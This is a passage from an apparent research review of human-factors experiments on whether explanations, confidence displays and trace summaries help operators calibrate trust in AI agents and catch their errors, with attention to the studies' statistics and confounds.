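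With the fuller display, students accepted more correct advice, had higher sensitivity, decided faster and reported less workload. They also leaned more towards accepting the aid's advice, and they did not reject wrong advice more often. Their trust rose (p = 0.01), but because the aid's reliability was constant, the experiment cannot show whether this higher trust was better calibrated.

Surprisingly, the students caught no more errors with the fuller display, even though it contained the evidence they needed. They may have read the charts as reasons for Plan A instead of checking them against the map. The aid also made an error that didn't affect its choice in 10% of the trials where its advice was right, so a student who spotted a missing symbol still had to work out whether it made the advice wrong.

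Other experiments with similar tasks had less favourable results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), who found that greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with an aid, worse at rejecting its wrong advice and less sensitive overall. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let people check the aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. People with the more transparent aid checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

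Trust can also rise while people's behaviour stays the same. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised average trust in an aid from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 (p = 0.03). The aid was right 87% of the time. People followed 71% of its wrong recommendations, and the explanation did not detectably change that rate.

Studies of one-off decision aids have found the same tendency towards acceptance. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In the 2026 study of drone cyberattack alerts by Nguyen and co-workers, people who saw explanations also agreed with the system more, but that alone doesn't account for their better decisions. The group without explanations agreed with 74% of the system's verdicts, and the group with the dashboard agreed with 86%. If each alert had only two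 possible answers, people who agreed at random at those rates would be right 60% and 64% of the time. The groups actually scored 62% and 74%, so the dashboard probably helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones as well as making them more likely to agree.

### An aid that is right 65% or 90% of the time

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used a similar vehicle task with two levels of reliability, so it does test calibration between agents. The 193 participants were randomly assigned to an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of trials. Everyone saw the aid's final score for each vehicle on each criterion, and half of each group also saw how the aid had calculated those scores. Each person made 120 decisions, choosing a plan and judging whether the aid's information was accurate.

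People trusted the more reliable aid more, with average trust of 3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. The fuller explanation did not change average trust or significantly widen the gap between the aids. Even without it, people had learned which aid deserved more trust.

Participants had other good ways to judge each aid's reliability. The instructions described one aid as "highly reliable" and the other as "only reasonably reliable", and everyone got feedback after every decision. An operator who knows an agent's record may learn little about its overall reliability from explanations. Explanations could matter more when feedback is rare or late, but this experiment cannot show that.

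The fuller explanation did affect reliance. People used correct advice from the 65% reliable aid less than from the 90% reliable aid when given the shorter explanation, but this difference was no longer significant with the fuller one. The fuller explanation therefore helped people use a mediocre aid when it was right. Gegoff and colleagues describe this as better trust calibration, although the evidence comes from the advice people accepted, not their trust ratings.

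The results were different when the advice was wrong. People using the 90% reliable aid rejected 67% of its wrong plans with the shorter explanation and 65% with the fuller one. With the fuller explanation, people using the 65% reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examine explanations less closely when an aid is usually right, which would be a sensible use of their time but would make them more likely to miss its rare mistakes. The evidence for this is weak, because the 90% reliable aid proposed at most 12 wrong plans in 120 trials, and a test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the explanation was not significant (p = 0.12).

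These results differ sharply from those of the scout-robot study by Wang and her co-workers, where explanations nearly closed the gap in trust. One likely reason is that the scout robot's messages often made its mistakes easy to spot. For example, a teammate who read that the microphone had picked up hostile voices could survive an error by the camera. In the vehicle task, operators had to compare charts, symbols and numbers to find an error, so an aid with 65% reliability remained a nuisance to work with even when it was well explained. The comparison groups also differed, because some people in the scout-robot study got no explanation, while everyone in the vehicle task got at least the shorter one.

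### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure, seemingly the most direct way to help an operator trust an agent case by case, worked well for the faulty scout robot, but two later experiments found no overall benefit.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information alongside their displays. For about half of the students, the Recommender labelled its advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the students knew from training meant 90% and 60%. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than the others, but they clearly used them. When advice was labelled "somewhat" confident, they accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong, took longer and reported more workload. The labels changed students' bias towards accepting advice from trial to trial but did not improve their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

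Part of the explanation is that advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than a coin toss, so a student with no other information should accept it. The label could improve decisions only if it led students to examine the doubtful cases more effectively, and apparently it did not. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their study with one by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. When that aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who rejected its advice would usually be correct.

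The consequences of a mistake also matter. The scout robot's teammate loses about a minute by putting on protective gear unnecessarily, but entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, so even a small doubt is a good reason to ignore the robot's declaration that a building is safe. In the vehicle task, wrongly rejecting advice counted the same as any other wrong answer.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence figures in a simulated ship. An aid called Caskade advised 56 students on avoiding another vessel, and half of them saw its confidence in each recommendation. The researchers made the aid less accurate on difficult encounters, where turning left or right would leave similar distances between the ships.

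| Encounter | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Turn advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect on how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. Average trust was 7.24 out of 10 with the figures and 8.10 without them (p = 0.23). Students with the figures followed 61% of the wrong advice, and students without them followed 51%. In groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

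Pharmer and colleagues conclude that this form of transparency was ineffective. But the displayed figures were a poor guide to the aid's accuracy, ranging only from 65% to 80% while its actual accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. A student who saw 78% could not have known that advice with such a figure was always right. Accurate figures might have worked better.

The students still followed the aid less on difficult encounters, where it made more mistakes, as the last column of the table shows for both groups combined. Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to follow it more, since people might rely on an aid when they find a problem hard. They suggest that the students noticed the aid's errors and lost trust in it, or were overconfident in their own judgement.

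An earlier experiment in the same paper appears more encouraging. The researchers told 72 students that Caskade took the rules for avoiding collisions into account. The students followed 72% of its correct turn advice, compared with 66% in a 2020 study with an older version, and 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85%. However, participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and the researchers had also changed Caskade's algorithm to include the collision rules, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

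### Reasons that help operators override an agent

The best evidence that an explanation can make operators reject more wrong advice comes from an Army experiment with RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a team of robots. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people supervise a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for enemies and answering their commander's questions. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to avoid danger, six of which were wrong.

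The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three types of message. In one, RoboLeader only suggested the change. In another, it also gave a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. In the third, it gave the reason and how many hours ago it had received the report.

| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
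| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

A short reason cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds (p = 0.001) without significantly increasing rejection of right ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, people became better at telling good suggestions from bad (d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.2) and less inclined to say yes (c moved from −0.8 to −0.2), unlike the students in the vehicle task.

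RoboLeader's stated reason probably helped because people could check it immediately. The commander's messages confirmed whether there was activity in an area, and two messages in each mission gave grounds for overriding the agent. A person who read that the agent wanted to avoid a bomb knew which messages to compare that with, while someone who saw only the suggestion had the same facts but had to work out which ones mattered.

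Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. A six-hour-old report may or may not still be valid, and the message didn't indicate how much weight to give its age. Wright and colleagues had included the age to encourage people to evaluate the information. They conclude that it instead created ambiguity, which people dealt with by deferring to the agent. Overload may also have contributed, although people with the longest messages did not report significantly more workload.

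The group that performed best, which was given only the reason, trusted RoboLeader least. The overall differences in trust were not significant, but this group trusted RoboLeader significantly less than the group that was also given the age of the report (p = 0.029). RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so lower trust may well have been better calibrated. However, the experiment tested only one level of reliability, so it cannot confirm this.

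In the scout-robot study, by contrast, better decisions came with higher trust. People may have credited whoever supplied the correction. The scout robot's own messages included the doubt or the conflicting sensor reading that saved the teammate, while operators in the convoy study learned of the agent's mistake from the commander's messages. If so, the same improvement in reliance can raise or lower trust in the agent, depending on who supplies the correction.

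In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave people information about possible events on the proposed alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. This fits the idea that a reason helps most when it tells operators something they don't already know. The more ambiguous messages again seemed to make people more likely to defer to the agent, and differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

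### Warnings timed to over-trust

Another approach is to intervene only when the operator seems to trust the agent too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that inspects roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% once a thunderstorm began. The screen showed the inspection's current reliability throughout.

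The software inferred over-trust from participants' choices, without asking them about trust. It gave a cue if someone chose automatic inspection during the storm, when a person would do better, and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." A comparison group got no cues.

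People without cues hardly reacted to the storm, despite the indicator, the thunder and the poor visibility. They inspected 15% of the pictures themselves in good weather and 22% in bad, a difference that was not significant. People who got the written message inspected 17% in good weather and 63% in bad, and the other cues had smaller effects. So continuously displaying the agent's reliability was not enough to make people act on it, at least over a few minutes.

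It is less clear that the cues calibrated anyone's trust. The written message was close to an instruction, and people may have followed it without changing their opinion of the drone. Okamura and Yamada did not measure trust with a questionnaire. In the storm, d′ was 0.92 with the written message and 0.38 without cues, but this d′ measures how well the person and drone together detected potholes, not how well people told right advice from wrong. It would rise if people just did more inspections themselves, since their own inspections were correct about 86% of the time. Overall accuracy was 72% with the written message and 60% without cues, and the differences among the five groups were not significant.

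The results also cover only 116 of the 194 participants, because the others steered the drone too far off course to inspect enough checkpoints in time. A more basic limit is that the software must detect when the operator would do better than the agent. The researchers could arrange this in a simulator by linking the agent's accuracy to the weather. In the field, a system that could detect exactly when its agent was unreliable could often hand over the task without waiting for the operator to make a poor choice.

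### Choosing an agent and approving its plan

Researchers can avoid having to interpret trust scores by asking people to choose between agents, but so far there is little evidence that explanations improve these choices. In the experiments by Huber and co-workers and by Gajcin and Dusparic, the new explanations did not help people choose better. A choice also shows only how people rank the agents, so someone who correctly chooses the better of two dangerous robots can still trust it far too much.

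Many operators of software agents have one agent and must instead decide whether to let it carry out a particular plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) studied this with 248 people and a language-model agent that handled everyday tasks such as flight bookings and credit card payments. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary, but people easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely seemed plausible.

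The scout robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, so its wrong declarations tended to look different from its right ones. A language model, however, can write a wrong plan as fluently as a right one. To judge when to trust such an agent, the operator needs some other sign that a plan is wrong, such as a date on a booking page that doesn't match the one requested.

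## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

A date on a booking page that doesn't match the one requested can alert an operator to a mistake, but the tickets are still for the wrong day. To deal with an agent's error, the operator has to:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. locate the step where it went wrong;
3. name the cause, such as a calendar that opened on the wrong month;
4. correct the result without adding a new mistake.

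*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, from surface checks to a resolved defect, in people who supervise a coding agent.

The share of errors that operators correct is the product of their success rates at each stage. Suppose they notice half of an agent's errors, locate 80% of those they notice, name the cause of 80% of those they locate, and correct 80% of those whose cause they name. They then correct 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%, of all errors. An explanation that let them name the cause every time would raise this to 32%, while one that made them notice every error would double it to 51%. Operators can skip locating errors and naming their causes by discarding the result and redoing the work, but then they lose most of the time they saved by delegating it.

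People can notice an error without being able to locate it, even in a short piece of reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. This was a one-off task with no agent to supervise. Each student judged whether ten solutions were correct and identified the faulty step in any they thought wrong. Some read plain text, while others saw the same steps in one of three interactive formats, with colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem. With plain text, students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly but located the faulty step only 66.1% of the time. With an interactive graph that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, they judged 85.6% correctly and located the faulty step 85.2% of the time.

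The scores for noticing errors are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group did, so the interactive formats may have just made students more suspicious. Locating the error is a stricter test, since a suspicious student still has to pick the right step out of four to seven. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for noticing, locating and response time, which is almost certainly a copying error. However, its separate comparisons favour all three interactive formats on both noticing and locating. Every student saw the reasoning in some form, so the study can't show whether seeing it is better than seeing only the answer.

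### Whether checking is worth the effort

People often accept an AI's wrong answers without checking them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose to do this, often sensibly. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it, or do the task alone, and weighs the effort of each against the benefit of being right. An explanation helps if it makes checking easier, but if following it takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the calories in a photo of a meal, and the explanation was a list of ingredients whose calories they would have had to estimate and add up.

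By this reasoning, a check has to be faster than redoing the work, and it also has to take less time than unchecked errors would add on average. In an invented example, an agent fills in a form that would take a person six minutes. It is wrong one time in five, and an error discovered later takes ten minutes longer to deal with than one caught at once. Accepting the form unchecked therefore adds two minutes on average. If an explanation makes a four-minute check possible, checking is faster than redoing the form, but someone who wants to save time will still accept it unchecked. Checking has to become faster as the agent improves. If the agent is wrong only one time in 50, a check saves time only if it takes less than 12 seconds.

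Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, another one-off adviser, suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was the path it had taken, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, highlighting the path did not change how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance. The researchers also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but found no clear one. Directions in words ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than a highlighted path and worked no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as the argument predicts.

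One version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This was the most striking result, but the group was small, and the researchers recruited it separately from the comparison group. Even if 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong suggestion with the blue path, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

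Supporters of this argument can account for any failed explanation after the fact by saying that it didn't save enough effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues do this with their own medium-sized mazes and with other researchers' experiments. An independent measure of how much people value an explanation would make the argument easier to test, and their last study provides one. They asked 76 people to choose between working without an explanation for 100 credits and working with one for less. People would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This suggests that people value explanations that save them effort. But the first study found no clear reduction in over-reliance in the medium-sized mazes, so people may value an explanation that doesn't help them reject errors.

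The argument fits the convoy experiment by Wright and co-workers, where people rejected more wrong suggestions when the agent gave a short reason they could easily check. But explanations were unusually likely to help in the mazes, because every mistake left visible evidence in the path, which is not true of most agents' mistakes.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Even when an explanation contains the evidence and is quick to check, people may not notice any reason to check it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. This study also tested one-off advice. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. The formula was a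 faithful explanation because the model used exactly that formula to make its predictions.

People who saw a simple two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. They could have improved their estimates by following it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

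The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. The model overpriced it because it counted the bathrooms without accounting for how few bedrooms there were. People who saw the model's formula could have worked this out, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see it (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

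In the third experiment, people made their own estimate of each price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment tested a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less when there was no warning, but the formula made no significant difference when there was one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with numbers and drew their attention away from the apartment. The warning would then have helped by pointing out what they would otherwise have missed. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the researchers did not report directly testing whether the warning narrowed the gap. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the comparison with the warning (p = 0.10) does not rule out a smaller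 gap.

These results limit the argument that people miss errors because checking takes too much effort. People could see at a glance that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, so effort can't have been the main obstacle. Understanding the model also didn't ensure that people caught its errors, since those who could best predict its output were among those who corrected its large mistake least.

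### Errors in a web agent's action trace

A web agent's finished work is harder to check than a maze or a price, because its record can include dozens of steps and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

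In the first study, people used the standard action trace while the agent worked on three tasks at once. They could intervene and try again. The researchers counted the attempts that ended with a wrong result the person had not corrected.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
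| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The aquarium task shows that people can notice an error without correcting it. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

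The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart when the cart in the browser held only two, and the participant believed the trace. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to a section of appetisers whose heading was visible on the page. The trace did not show that this step was missing, so a reader had to think of what the agent should have done. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive. The study had no group without a trace, so it does not show whether people would have missed more errors without one.

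### Three ways to summarise the trace

The second study tested three shorter summaries, with the full trace still available. People judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text with links from its claims to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests to a museum.

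| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had the easier ones. The participants' comments are more informative than the ranking. Half of the participants gave the agent's sensible-looking process as a reason for accepting a wrong answer. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

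A flowchart of an agent's plan can look right even if the agent made an error in carrying it out. To work out the saving on aquarium passes, for example, an agent should look up the daily price for each person, multiply by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A reader can check those steps in seconds, and they look right even if the agent guessed one of the prices. Looking at the process could help when the error was in the plan. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a step: reading a hotel or trail review to see whether the reviewer had a child.

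The flowchart and the maze with the blue path both made checking easier, but with opposite results. The blue path made it easy to check the step that was wrong, while the flowchart made it easy to check whether the approach was reasonable, which it usually was. So the argument that explanations help by making checking easier holds only if the easier check would reveal the error. If an explanation makes some other check easier, people may do that one and stop.

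### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a plain trace. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

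| | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, wrong answers that people rejected | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, wrong answers that people accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate it:

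g = correction × (average with new interface − average with plain trace) / standard deviation

For the time people took to reject wrong answers, g ≈ 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65, where 0.97 is the correction and 61.7 seconds is the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The intervals are wide. The one for −0.65 runs from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower, so the study does not establish that the interface saves time. The interval for confidence starts at about zero. Both are probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats each answer as coming from a different person, although each person gave several.

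The two largest effects have another problem. The researchers randomised the order of interfaces and tasks, but people's own judgements determined which answers counted as errors found or missed. If the new interface helped people find only the easiest errors, the average time to find an error would fall even if nobody worked faster.

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the plain trace and the same number with the new interface, so in this small sample the new interface did not help them catch more errors. Its overall advantage of two correct judgements came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers.

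With the new interface, people were more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23). With the plain trace, they were about equally confident whether they missed an error (3.64) or caught it (3.54). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused the difference. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A tick could look like the result of an independent check when it only repeated the agent's claim.

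Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences between the interfaces. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday use, so the interface could have a larger effect there, good or bad.

### Naming the cause of a failure

Explanations have more clearly helped people work out why an agent failed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. They added a second network that works backwards. If a user wanted the agent to fetch milk, the first network predicts the situation after the agent has fetched it, and the second reconstructs the earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen to do so. The user sees a picture of that earlier situation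 next to the real one, and the difference suggests why the agent didn't fetch the milk.

Seventy people watched videos of an agent that failed to make coffee, or made it inefficiently, in a simple game world. In each video, the researchers had changed something in the kitchen or its surroundings. All participants saw four still pictures from the video, and 37 of them also saw what the agent had expected at each point. Participants then tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

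| What the researchers had done | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences are large and statistically significant in all four cases. People with explanations also reported less mental effort (p < 0.001) and took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per case.

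However, participants did not have to complete the earlier stages themselves. They knew the agent had gone wrong, and one of the four pictures always came from the moment it did. They also did not have to correct the error. Singh and colleagues hope people could use such explanations to rearrange an agent's surroundings so that it succeeds, but they did not test this.

The benefit may also have come simply from letting participants compare the changed room with the original. The researchers trained each agent in a single fixed layout to make it fail when something moved. The agent's expectations would therefore have looked much like the original room. Showing another group an ordinary picture of that room would test whether the agent's expectations added anything.

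People who saw the explanations also reported more trust (p = 0.034), even though they had just watched four failures. They may have found a failure less worrying once they knew its cause, as in Dzindolet and co-workers' experiments with the camouflaged soldier. Being less worried would be reasonable for someone who can keep the kitchen exactly as it was, but anyone else should expect these agents to fail again. At least one item in the questionnaire referred to "the tool", so some people may have been rating the error report instead of the agent.

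### Explanations, trust and false advice

Higher trust could undo some of an explanation's benefit if people who trust an AI more also accept more of its mistakes. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this in an experiment with one-off advice. The researchers asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them the AI's verdict and let them change their answer. For 102 of them, the verdict came with an explanation of how much each feature of the car had contributed to it. The researchers tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

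They report that transparency had two opposing effects, where transparency means how transparent people said the AI was, not whether they got an explanation. It directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. It also raised their trust in the AI's competence and made them hold the AI more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with accepting more false advice.

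In the randomised comparison, people who got explanations rated the AI as more transparent. But getting an explanation correlated at only 0.105 with the number of right answers people gave up for wrong ones (roughly 1.1 per person with explanations and 0.85 without), and at only 0.097 with trust. With 200 people, chance could easily produce either correlation (p is about 0.14 and 0.17). If explanations had any effect on how often people accepted false advice, the data suggest it was an increase.

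The two opposing effects come from a mediation analysis, which tries to divide the link between two variables into separate routes. Matschak and colleagues estimated how rated transparency was related to accepting false advice through trust, through responsibility, and directly:

| Route | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust | 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.211 |
| Through responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.217 |
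| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Total | | 0.173 |

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent changed more right answers to wrong ones (total effect, p = 0.015), although the estimate of the direct effect is negative.

This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because the study randomly assigned explanations but not people's opinions. A general liking for technology could produce these links, just as it could produce one between rated explainability and trust. People also filled in the questionnaire after judging all 12 cars, so someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times may have reported trusting it partly for that reason.

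The direct estimate is especially fragile. It compares people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible but differed in how transparent they found it. Since trust and rated transparency correlated at 0.77, the sample can't have contained many such people, and the estimate only just reached significance (p = 0.045). To find out whether trust itself makes people accept false advice, researchers would have to vary trust separately from the explanation, for instance by randomly assigning participants to read a good or bad report of the AI's past record before they start.

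## What else can produce the result: confounds and designs that remove them

Random assignment makes two groups alike, on average, in everything except what the researchers changed. But adding an explanation also puts more words on the screen, often adds facts about the task, keeps people with the agent longer and hints at what the researchers hope to find. Any of these could raise trust or improve decisions without teaching anyone how the agent works. Other features of a study can hide a real effect.

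### The wrong comparison group, or none

How much an explanation seems to help depends first on what researchers compare it with. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments on AI aids for one-off classification tasks. People who got an AI's answers with explanations outperformed people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). They outperformed people who got the same kind of answers without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them between 52% and 53% of the time. Researchers who compare explained advice with no advice therefore attribute to the explanation a benefit that comes mostly from the advice.

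An earlier, smaller analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), estimated the gain over AI alone at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

Weak studies may account for part of this small gain. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials.

| Risk of bias | Gain over AI alone | Gain over no aid |
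|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| High | 0.28 | no studies |

Without the high-risk studies, the gain over AI alone falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. But only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, and the pattern does not hold in the comparison with unaided people, so this does not show that poor methods always inflate results.

One fault Haag looked for was excluding participants after assigning them to groups, which also happens in research on agents. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers about trust were inconsistent, and Okamura and Yamada analysed 116 of 194 participants. Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing everyone they assigned, or by excluding people only for reasons that arose before the explanation appeared.

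Many studies have no suitable comparison group. Haag found about 235 reports that tested the right kinds of explanation and measured people's performance, but excluded 82 because they had no control group. Many more papers involve no participants. Saulières counts user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23%) on explaining reinforcement-learning agents. The survey also counts 55 papers that compare their method with another, so one of the two counts may be wrong. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of papers report evidence from a human evaluation. Its keyword search misses papers that describe their participants in other words, so the true share is probably higher.

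### Eight ratings of a strategy-game agent

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) illustrates the problem with making a claim about trust when nobody rates the alternative. It explains an agent that plays MicroRTS, a small strategy game, by drawing a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another. An arrow might show, for example, that more barracks lead to more long-range units. The user study was partly meant to test whether people trust the agent more when they understand it better.

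Eight experienced players of strategy games rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 4.38 for confidence, 4.00 for predictability and 4.75 for reliability. They rated only the new explanations. Without ratings of trust in the agent with no explanation or a different one, the study cannot show that trust rose. For reliability, the players rated whether the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies, which is a judgment about the explanations. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

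The study did compare participants' predictions of what would happen next in the game with and without the graph. All eight predictions were right with the graph, and four of eight were right without it. Each person worked under both conditions. If everyone answered one question in each, four people were right only with the graph and nobody was right only without it. A split this one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight.

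The two conditions also differed in more than the graph. People without the graph could look back at earlier moments in the game and saw scores for how much each feature mattered, while people with it could not look back. One question was which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and people with the graph could nearly get the answer by following its arrows.

### Participants who guess what the researchers want

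Zhang and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study, and participants thought aloud to an experimenter on a video call before rating the tool. These cues, which psychologists call demand characteristics, would let most people work out which answer would please the experimenter. There is no evidence that politeness raised the ratings, but the study had no way of detecting it.

The risk that participants rate an interface highly to be polite grows when each person tries both a plain interface and a new one, as in *HANSEL* and the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and co-workers, because it is usually obvious which one the researchers built. Researchers can make it less obvious by showing each person only one version, describing the study neutrally ("we are testing a robot's messages") and keeping the person who runs the session unaware of the condition. Paying participants for good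 decisions also helps, because someone who gives a higher questionnaire rating to be polite may not give up money by following bad advice.

### Reasons with nothing in them

In an experiment by Langer and co-workers, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let the researcher go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

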